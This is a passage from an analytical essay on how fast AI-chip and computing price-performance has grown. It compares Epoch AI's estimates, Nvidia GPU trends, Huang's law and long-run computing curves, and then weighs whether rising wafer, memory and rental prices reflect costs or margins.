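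The rate depended on which GPUs Epoch counted. For 26 models that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning systems, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years (40% growth a year), with a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch suspected that part of this growth came from laboratories spending more on top GPUs over time, rather than from better technology. For the GPUs that offered the most operations per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years (26% a year). These GPUs improved more slowly than the average GPU, which was catching up with them. Epoch settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

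GPUs did better than ordinary processors in these years, but not by a huge margin. If the cost of computing on Intel's chips fell by 15% to 20% a year after 2010, as Flamm's benchmark results imply, their price-performance grew by 18% to 25% a year.

### AI chips since 2023

A list of models gives a chip that hardly anyone bought as much weight as a bestseller. In its 2026 series, Epoch AI therefore counts what buyers actually got for their money. For each quarter it calculates

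performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

over 24 kinds of AI chip. This is the same as averaging the chips' performance per dollar and weighting each chip by its share of spending.

To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so in most cases switching to a shorter format doesn't raise the score.

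The computing power that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, rose from about 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate.

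Performance per dollar grew unevenly. Until mid-2024, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and its close relative the H200, and performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. In the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, took 79% of spending, and average performance per dollar rose by less than 3%. The data include only one change of generation, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on how one fits the trend. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40% a year.

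A longer comparison suggests that the recent gains were not a fluke. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That improvement also averages 49% a year over the nine years.

Prices are the weakest part of the series. Nvidia rarely publishes them, so Epoch estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. It lowers the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but gives every other chip a single price, which misses later discounts. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. By these estimates, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at the end of 2025,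 while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times.

The treatment of Google and Amazon raises the average, but it doesn't explain the growth. Epoch's quarterly figures for Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 imply growth of 46% a year from the first quarter to the last, slightly more than the 40% for all chips.

### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres from 2007 to 2025. Flamm, whose work is central to the evidence for a slowdown in ordinary processors, is one of the paper's four authors. They fitted a separate trend to each kind of performance, and then to its ratio to the launch price:

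| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (FP16) | 62.3% | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit operations (FP32) | 51.4% | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| 64-bit operations (FP64), chips with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 4.9% | 14.4 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

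Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between a chip and its memory. For chips with the cheaper of the two types of memory that Nvidia uses, bandwidth per dollar grew only 4.6% a year. These prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would add three or four percentage points to the growth in 16-bit operations per dollar.

So the gains went mainly to users whose programs can work with short numbers and don't need much data for each calculation. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit precision, and Nvidia has been giving 64-bit arithmetic less space on its chips. Among its top chips, 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since declined. AMD's best chip of 2025 does 63 times as many 64-bit operations per second as Nvidia's, so the decline is a commercial choice rather than a limit of the technology.

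The slow growth in memory bandwidth matters for AI as well. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can do for each byte it fetches has grown 32.5% a year, so programs have to reuse their data more to keep the arithmetic units busy. Between two generations of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, 4-bit speed rises by 50% while memory bandwidth stays the same, according to specifications given by Epoch AI. A program limited by memory bandwidth would run no faster on the newer rack.

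But peak arithmetic can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate of the world's capacity to run AI agents, based on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures are totals for all chips, not per dollar, but they suggest that recent systems have improved in ways that peak arithmetic doesn't measure.

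The 40.8% figure also includes a large one-time gain. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and "tensor cores", which multiply small tables of numbers in a single step, in 2017. Together they raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14% a year, so without it 16-bit performance per dollar would probably have grown by no more than about 24% a year. Epoch has usually kept tensor cores and ordinary cores in separate trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because the two compete for space on the chip and a buyer benefits from whichever is faster. That is reasonable for a record of what buyers got, but a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming another improvement of that size.

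In their data, Nvidia's B300 does 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, rather than the usual two. Multiplying by the number of bits therefore doesn't fully cancel out the speed gained from the shorter format, and the chip's score is about 55% higher than it would be at the usual ratio. This affects Epoch's spending series too, because the GB300, from the same generation, took more than half of the spending in the series' last quarter. If the GB300's 4-bit speed were only double its 8-bit speed, the trend for 2023–2025 would be about 40% a year instead of 49%. The extra speed only helps models that can run in four bits.

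AI chips have nearly matched the late-1990s pace of improvement in performance, but not in price-performance. The 16-bit performance of each year's best Nvidia chip grew 68.7% annually, only a little less than Flamm had measured for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. But Nvidia's launch prices rose 14.8% a year on average, and 22.7% a year for the best chips. In the late 1990s, the official quality-adjusted price of a processor halved every year, so performance per dollar doubled.

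### Huang's law

A much higher growth rate for GPUs is known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch's 2022 study uses an early version, a 25-fold gain every five years, or 90% a year. Nvidia's 2024 version is a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion for the B200 in 2024, or 138% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues reject the law because it rests on only five GPUs or chip generations and compares different kinds of operations, such as 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit ones on the B200. The shorter format accounts for a factor of about four. Another factor of two comes from "sparsity", a shortcut that works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without these, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. The law also leaves out price. If the price rose 22.7% a year, as it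 did for Nvidia's best chips generally, performance per dollar grew by about 50% a year.

The law has a more serious problem as a forecast, because a number needs at least one bit. A 4-bit format can therefore be halved at most two more times, even if AI models would still work at such low precision. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, most of the easy gains from shorter formats had already been captured by 2025.

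### Why the estimates differ

Most of these estimates don't contradict one another, because they answer different questions:

| Estimate | Chips | Price | Number format | Period | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Average of 470 GPUs | One per model | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPU each month | One per model | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 26% |
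| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | One per model | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% |
| Epoch AI's hardware database | Average of about 170 AI chips | Launch | 16-bit and 32-bit, separately | To 2024 | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Average Nvidia data-centre GPU | Launch, not inflation-adjusted | 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Average Nvidia data-centre GPU | Launch, not inflation-adjusted | 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% |
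| Epoch AI, 2026 | All AI chips sold, weighted by spending | Estimated transaction price | Operations × bits | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Huang's law, 2024 | Nvidia's top chips | None | Shortest available | 2016–2024 | 138% per chip |

The number format makes the most difference to the level of performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, does about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, but 661 trillion 8-bit ones on its tensor cores and 1,321 trillion with sparsity. All three are correct peak figures for a card that cost $1,600. Mixing formats can also inflate a comparison over time. According to Epoch's overview, the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100. That ratio fits a comparison of the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain is only eight or nine times.

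The choice between average and best chips matters less, though it can raise or lower the measured rate of improvement. The best-value GPUs in Epoch's 2022 study improved more slowly than the average. Nvidia's top performers in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data also improved more slowly than the average, by two or three percentage points a year, because their prices rose so fast.

Launch prices are easier to find than transaction prices, but they miss later discounts and aren't always what buyers actually paid. Nvidia sells its best chips mainly through negotiated bulk deals, and Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find a reliable price. Another Epoch AI analysis divides the price of a complete server by the eight GPUs in it, which includes the cost of connecting them. Without the adjustment for inflation, Epoch's 49%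 would be 45%.

The 49% estimate also covers only three years, which happened to include one very successful new generation of chips. Estimates that cover a decade or more and keep to one number format mostly lie between 26% and 41% a year. A forecaster with no other information would do better to start from these longer records and treat the 49% as a sign that growth in AI chips has not slowed yet.

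### More than a century of computing

The long-run argument starts from the fact that silicon chips are only the latest way to compute. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, plotted calculations per second per $1,000 from 1900 onwards, covering mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upwards, so the doubling time has been getting shorter. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. On this view, each technology follows an S-curve, and another has taken over by the time it levels off. A slowdown in transistor shrinking would then show only that silicon is near the top of its curve.

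Nordhaus's data give the idea some support. Nordhaus estimated trends in the cost of a computation from 235 machines, ranging from early calculators to the PCs of 2006. Before 1945 the cost fell by less than 1% a year. Converted from his logarithmic rates, the later declines were:

| Period | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
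| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

In Nordhaus's data, progress slowed for three decades and then became faster than ever. A forecast of permanent slowdown made in 1985 would have been badly wrong. Nordhaus could not explain the slow years, and when he tried a second method, they fell somewhat earlier, in the 1960s and 1970s. He points out that the gains of the last three decades in his data came from improving the same basic design of computer and chip, so the recovery didn't require a new technology. His figures are therefore good evidence that a slowdown can reverse, but weaker evidence that new technology causes the reversal.

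*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, by Nagy, Farmer and two co-authors, tests the acceleration formally. Nagy and colleagues used six series on data storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured both by performance and by performance per dollar. Five of them start in the nineteenth century. They fitted the equation

performance = (1 + λ × (α + β × t))^(1 ÷ λ)

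where t is the year and α, β and λ are constants to estimate. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth. If λ is negative, the doubling time shortens by a fixed amount every year, equal to 0.69 times the size of λ. With a λ of −0.1, for example, it would be about seven years shorter at the end of a century than at the beginning.

λ was negative in all six series, by a statistically significant amount. But under this equation the doubling time eventually reaches zero, at which point performance becomes infinite. Since that is impossible, the trend has to break down at some point before then. The estimated dates are too uncertain to be of any use.

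Other curves fit the same data about as well. Two exponentials joined at a break, with slow growth before it and fast growth after, scored better than the accelerating curve in five of the six series, even after a penalty for having more constants. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the accelerating curve in four. Nagy and colleagues considered all these differences too small to show which curve is right, and could reject only the hypothesis of a single constant growth rate.

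If growth has been accelerating steadily, forecasts should assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking, but if growth sped up only once, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, there is no reason to expect it to speed up again. Nordhaus takes the second view and dates the change to about 1944.

One objection to all such curves is that they depend on a few doubtful early points. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates of the speed of early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Part of his evidence on the abacus comes from a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which a Japanese champion beat an American soldier with an electric calculator. The Kurzweil data are even harder to check. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find his sources or establish whether he had adjusted for inflation. A threefold error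 in Nordhaus's early estimates is small compared with a total gain of several trillionfold. It could distort the curve before 1940, when performance improved only about tenfold, but it could hardly remove the break that followed.

Another objection is that the unit of measurement changes over time. Nordhaus used addition time for the oldest machines, formulas based on speed and memory for early computers, and modern benchmarks for recent ones. Small errors could build up each time he linked one measure to the next. To test this, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By that direct measure it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, while his linked index gave 410 billion. He also argues that the changing mix of tasks makes his index understate progress, because no machine of a century ago could, at any price,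 do most of what a modern benchmark requires.

Nagy and colleagues also counted only record-breaking machines, because the records form a well-defined series even when data on ordinary machines are missing. But such a series can only rise and always ends with a record, so it can't show a stall in its final years. Nordhaus included ordinary machines and still found much faster growth after 1945, so the choice of record-breakers didn't create the acceleration. Neither dataset goes far beyond the mid-2000s, when the slowdown in ordinary processors began.

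*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, defends Kurzweil's curve. It adds a point for AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card, and puts the doubling time in that year at 0.93 years. The post attributes the doubling times of two to three years in other studies to their focus on a single technology, the GPU. Later data can test its prediction. On the accelerating curve, computing would be roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times on an ordinary exponential. Readers objected that transistors can't be smaller than atoms. The author replied that the argument is about price, which can also fall through cheaper manufacturing and larger volumes.

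So far Kurzweil's curve has been much too optimistic. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, price-performance would have risen almost eightfold over the period of Epoch's spending series, but it rose about 2.5-fold. Epoch's figure averages over everything buyers bought, though, while Kurzweil's curve follows selected machines. A former chip designer who commented on the post made a better comparison, using Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing in each year. A hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, the next took nine, and the latest, which ends with the RX 7600, took eleven. Growth on that list therefore slowed from about 115% a year to 52%, whereas growth on Kurzweil's curve speeds up.

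## Rising costs or rising prices

Nvidia's launch prices have risen by about 15% a year, so buyers have received only part of the improvement in its chips. If prices rose because chips have become permanently more expensive to make, price-performance will probably keep growing slowly. If sellers are instead earning unusually high profits, competition or new factories may push prices back down, and price-performance would then grow faster for a while.

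### Intel's costs from 2002 to 2014

Intel has published the most detailed figures on manufacturing costs. In 2015 it showed shareholders how the two terms of Flamm's identity, the cost of processing an area of silicon and the area per transistor, had changed since 2002. To keep the dollar amounts secret, it set each quantity to 1 at the 130 nm node. Flamm read these values off Intel's graph:

| Year | Node | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
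|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding. The cost of a transistor fell by 89% in twelve years, or 17% a year. If every node had halved the area and processing costs had stayed flat, it would have fallen 29% a year and ended at 0.016, about a seventh of the actual figure. Higher processing costs account for a factor of 2.5 of this difference, and smaller reductions in area account for the other factor of 2.8. Most nodes reduced the area per transistor by only 38%, mainly because the wiring between transistors was getting more complicated.

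Flamm doubts these figures. An identical 38% reduction at five nodes in a row looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements. In 2012 Intel had also told shareholders that the cost of a transistor fell 89% between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes, but in the 2015 version it fell only 74%. The 2012 version has costs falling by about 30% a year until 2007 and 18% a year afterwards, while the 2015 version has no slowdown. Flamm thinks Intel had stopped counting the transistors on real chips and switched to a theoretical density, which leaves out the extra space designers need for wiring.

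Still, in both versions the cost fell by 13% to 18% a year between 2007 and 2012. The slowdown was clearer afterwards. Intel forecast that its 10 nm node would cut the cost of a transistor by another 41%, but the node arrived in late 2019, more than five years after the previous one. Even if the forecast was right, the cost fell by only about 10% a year.

### The dispute over the 28 nm node

Many companies design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. Around 2012 several of these companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to. Some designers said a transistor cost more at the new 20 nm node than at the 28 nm node before it. Nvidia and AMD skipped 20 nm and kept their graphics chips at 28 nm for five years. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015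 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would continue to rise.

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued that transistor costs had stopped falling at 28 nm. He reports in Semiconductor Digest that Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion in 2023 and that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions the claim, but adds that, according to Google, transistors at 5 and 3 nm cost slightly more than at 28 nm. Or-Bach stands to gain from the argument because his company promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking. Flamm warns that charts of this kind rarely state which products and volumes they assume.

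Those volumes can explain most of the disagreement. Intel's figures cover wafer processing, but a chip also has fixed costs, which are the same whether the company makes a thousand chips or a hundred million. One is the set of masks that carry the circuit pattern, which cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Design costs far more. Flamm cites estimates from the research firm Gartner that designing an advanced system chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm, $170 million at 32/28 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm.

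Suppose that processing a 14 nm wafer costs $8,000, which is in the middle of Flamm's range. By Intel's figures, making the same transistors at 32 nm would cost 2.2 times as much, or about $17,500. A company that fills 5,000 wafers with one design, which lithography cost models treat as a fairly high volume, then pays:

| | 32/28 nm | 14 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Processing for 5,000 wafers' worth of 14 nm transistors | $87 million | $40 million |
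| Design | $170 million | $270 million |
| Total | $257 million | $310 million |

The newer node makes each transistor 20% more expensive for this company. At 100,000 wafers, it makes each transistor 44% cheaper, and the two nodes break even at about 10,500 wafers. Including the cost of masks would raise the break-even point a little. Intel may have shipped 300 to 400 million processors in 2014 and could sell one design as scores of different models, so it was far above the break-even point. Many foundry customers were below it.

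Designers therefore had good reason to stay with old nodes. Factories using 200 mm wafers were even adding capacity, although the leading manufacturers had moved on from that size. This had never happened before with an outdated wafer size.

Fixed costs may not explain the whole disagreement, because the price a foundry's customers pay includes its profit. Flamm cites a quality-adjusted index of foundry wafer prices by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, which fell 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. The decline was already slowing before the 28 nm node, but the index ends too early to test the complaints about later nodes.

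### The 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes

TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips but doesn't publish its prices. TechNode (2025) reported that TSMC had set the price of a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000. That is roughly twice the price of a 5 nm wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, which would put a 5 nm wafer at about $15,000. For 3 nm wafers, the market research firm TrendForce cites conflicting reports of about $20,000 and of $25,000 to $27,000.

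To keep the price of a transistor flat while the price of a wafer doubles, the number of transistors per wafer also has to double. TSMC has claimed much less than that. For a chip with a typical mix of logic, memory and other circuits, it has put the density at 3 nm at about 1.3 times that at 5 nm, and the density at 2 nm at 1.15 times that at 3 nm or slightly more. Dividing price by density gives:

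| Node | Reported wafer price | Transistors per area (5 nm = 1) | Price per transistor (5 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | about $15,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 nm | $20,000–27,000 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A transistor costs about a third more at 2 nm than at 5 nm, whereas at the old rate of improvement two nodes would have cut its cost by three quarters. A chip with little memory would do better, because logic circuits still shrink more than memory cells. TSMC has said that logic alone is about 1.6 times as dense at 3 nm as at 5 nm. At that density, a logic transistor is 17% cheaper at 3 nm than at 5 nm using a lower reported wafer price, and 13% more expensive using the highest.

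In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) models a steeper rise in cost for large AI chips, from about $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nm to about $11 at A16, TSMC's node after 2 nm. He is more confident that the cost is rising than about its exact level, and puts the A16 figure anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. By his account, the cost per transistor was flat or falling slightly up to 3 nm, and began to rise only at 2 nm.

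His 5 nm figure is plausible. Nvidia's H100, made with a 5 nm-class process, has 80 billion transistors and an area of 814 square millimetres, so about 63 fit on a wafer. At $15,000 a wafer, that comes to $240 a chip, or $3 per billion transistors, if every chip works. If 55% work, the cost is $5.40 per billion.

At that rate, all the transistors in an H100 cost about $430, while Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $26,000 for the chip in 2025. Doubling the cost of the transistors would add less than 2% to the price if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost. Rising transistor costs therefore explain little of the high price of AI chips so far. They matter more for cheap processors in phones and PCs, where silicon makes up a larger share of the price.

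### Why wafers cost more

Manufacturers used to offset rising costs by moving to larger wafers. The last such move, from 200 mm to 300 mm, came around the 130 nm node. In Intel's 2012 figures, the cost per transistor fell 68% at the next node, the largest drop in the series. In 2005 Intel expected to adopt 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 300 mm wafers, at its 22 nm node, but it never made the switch. Flamm considered even a later introduction highly uncertain.

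ASML's EUV machines with the larger aperture also cost more, at about €350 million each. They replace several exposures with one on the finest layers, but each exposure covers a smaller area, so a very large chip may need two exposures stitched together. New Electronics expects the slower output to raise the cost of big chips.

New transistor designs require more processing steps. In a nanosheet transistor, the gate must cover the underside of each sheet, which equipment can't reach in a straight line from above. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says manufacturers therefore rely more on atomic layer deposition, which builds up material one layer of atoms at a time. In earlier transitions, a factory could reuse 60% to 70% of its equipment. Bajarin reports that this share is falling sharply because much of the old equipment is unsuitable for nanosheets or for wiring that delivers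 power through the back of the wafer.

He estimates that a factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm. Over five years at full capacity, it would process three million wafers, so the capital cost is about $5,300 per wafer at 5 nm and $9,700 at 2 nm. This 80% increase is close to the doubling in the wafer price, so TSMC could have kept roughly the same percentage margin. In dollars, though, the extra capital cost covers less than a third of the $15,000 price increase. The rest went to other costs or to profit, but outsiders can't see how much went to each. TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025) attributes the company's price increases both to higher expenses, especially for its factories in Arizona, and to its market dominance.

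Rising costs have also reduced competition, which lets the remaining chipmakers charge more. As factories became more expensive, fewer companies could sell enough chips to pay for one. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, which left only Samsung, Intel and TSMC developing logic chips at the most advanced nodes.

Research has also become less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors, found that keeping transistor density growing at its usual pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of 7% a year. The paper measured effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Some of that spending went on designing products rather than shrinking transistors, so the true figure is uncertain. More research doesn't have to make each transistor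 more expensive if the industry's sales grow just as fast. But if sales stopped growing, manufacturers would have to accept lower profits, raise prices or slow the pace of improvement. SemiAnalysis likewise says that the industry's massive research efforts now yield small gains.

### Margins on processors and AI chips

Lower costs do not always lead to lower prices. Economists call the change in price per dollar of change in cost the pass-through rate. It is one in a perfectly competitive industry with constant returns to scale, but a dominant company may be able to keep part of any saving. Between 2010 and 2014, Intel's cost per transistor fell about 18% a year by its own figures, while Flamm's index of its quality-adjusted list prices fell only about 4% a year. From about 2010, Intel was trying hard to raise its profit margins, while its rival AMD had become much weaker. Intel's pricing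 therefore probably explains some of the slowdown in the decline of processor prices. But higher margins can't explain why the processors' benchmark scores were also improving more slowly.

Nvidia's margins are higher still. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and 74.8% in the same quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At a margin of 75%, customers pay $4 for every dollar of direct cost.

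A high margin makes computing expensive, but it doesn't slow the growth of price-performance unless it keeps rising. If a chip always sells for four times its cost, its price falls as fast as its cost does. Nvidia's margin was already 74.6% in late 2024 and has hardly changed since, so it can't have slowed progress much in those two years.

A falling margin would speed progress up for a while. The price is

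price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Suppose that performance per dollar grows 30% a year while the margin stays at 75%, and that competition then lowers the margin to 50% over four years. The price drops from four times the cost to twice the cost, which doubles performance per dollar on top of the usual growth. Spread over four years, a doubling adds a factor of 1.19 a year, so growth rises to 1.30 × 1.19 − 1, or 55% a year. Once the margin stops falling, growth returns to 30%:

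| Performance per dollar (start = 1) | Margin stays at 75% | Margin falls to 50% in four years |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 years | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| After 8 years | 8.2 | 16.3 |

A forecaster who expected the 55% annual growth to last would predict a 33-fold improvement after eight years, twice what buyers would get. Even if Nvidia gave up its whole margin, its chip prices would fall only to a quarter of their current level, a gain equal to about five years of growth at 30% a year. The percentage saving on a whole data centre would be smaller, because buildings and electricity would cost the same.

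By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but only the GB300's price includes a profit for the chip's designer. If the GB300 earns Nvidia's average margin of 75%, Nvidia could match the TPU's performance per dollar by lowering that margin to about 37%. The gap between the two chips may therefore reflect profit more than better technology. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and the prices they pay will allow a fairer comparison.

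### The memory shortage

Memory has caused the largest price increases since late 2025. AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, much of it high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and its forecast that they would rise another 55% to 60% in the following quarter. Together, these increases would more than double the price in six months. Manufacturers had shifted production towards servers and HBM, so memory for PCs became more expensive even though demand for PCs was weak.

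Prices were still rising in late 2026, though more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast price increases of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for flash in the last quarter. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites data from the research firm Counterpoint showing that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Some of that increase reflects a shift towards more expensive products such as HBM.

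The accounts of SK hynix, one of the three largest memory makers, show that higher costs explain little of the rise. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for the third quarter. According to Infobae's *SK Hynix logra ventas récord y triplica el beneficio* (2026), revenue grew 328% in a year and operating profit 632%, which raised the operating margin from 47% to 80%. These figures imply that costs rose from about 13 trillion to 21 trillion won while revenue rose by 80 trillion, so about 90% of the additional revenue was operating profit.

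SK hynix's profit is a cost to the companies that buy its memory. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions" in August 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'*. Nvidia had already raised its prices in response. In November it still expected its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the next quarter, then recover to between 72% and 73% in its next fiscal year, NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported. Its customers will therefore bear most of the increase in memory costs.

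TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If memory accounts for 47% of a bill and its price has tripled, the bill is about 46% higher than it would have been at the old price. That increase would cancel more than a year of normal growth in price-performance. Epoch's spending series ends in 2025, so it excludes nearly all of this increase.

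### Rental prices in 2026

Many users rent AI chips by the hour, and in 2026 even old chips became more expensive to rent. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Silicon Data figures showing that an hour on an H100 cost just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August. The hourly price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

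Prices from the data firm Ornn also show an increase, but reports differ on its size. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also on iXBT, gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips. It adds that prices first fell, and that the H100 and B200 were about 23% below their January level at one point in the first quarter. Both articles take the figures from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

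Advertised prices are higher than what customers typically pay. The median advertised price of an H100 in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in an index of transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, and for a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50. Nebius also raised the price of ordinary processors by 25% and of the memory rented with them by 41%, so users who don't need AI chips were paying more too.

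If the rent for an H100 rose from $2 to $2.74, a dollar bought 27% less computing on the same chip. Higher manufacturing costs can't have directly caused the increase, because the chips went on sale years earlier and their owners had already paid for them. Old chips can gain value when new ones are scarce or become more expensive, and the rising price of memory may have contributed by making new chips more expensive. A shortage of data centres or electricity would also raise rents, and the rental figures don't separate these causes.

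### Telling a shortage from a lasting rise in cost

The most useful evidence will be how profit margins change when new memory factories open. If prices and margins fall together, the increase was mostly due to the shortage. If margins return to normal while prices stay high, costs have risen. SK hynix's figures are currently strong evidence of a shortage, and DRAM prices started falling quickly again after the slower decline of 1985–1995.

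It may take years to find out whether costs have risen or only prices, because SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It told investors its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. The company has an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts, but it already has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Those contracts could keep some buyers' prices high even after the shortage eases, so prices on new contracts will be a better sign of whether it has eased than average prices will.

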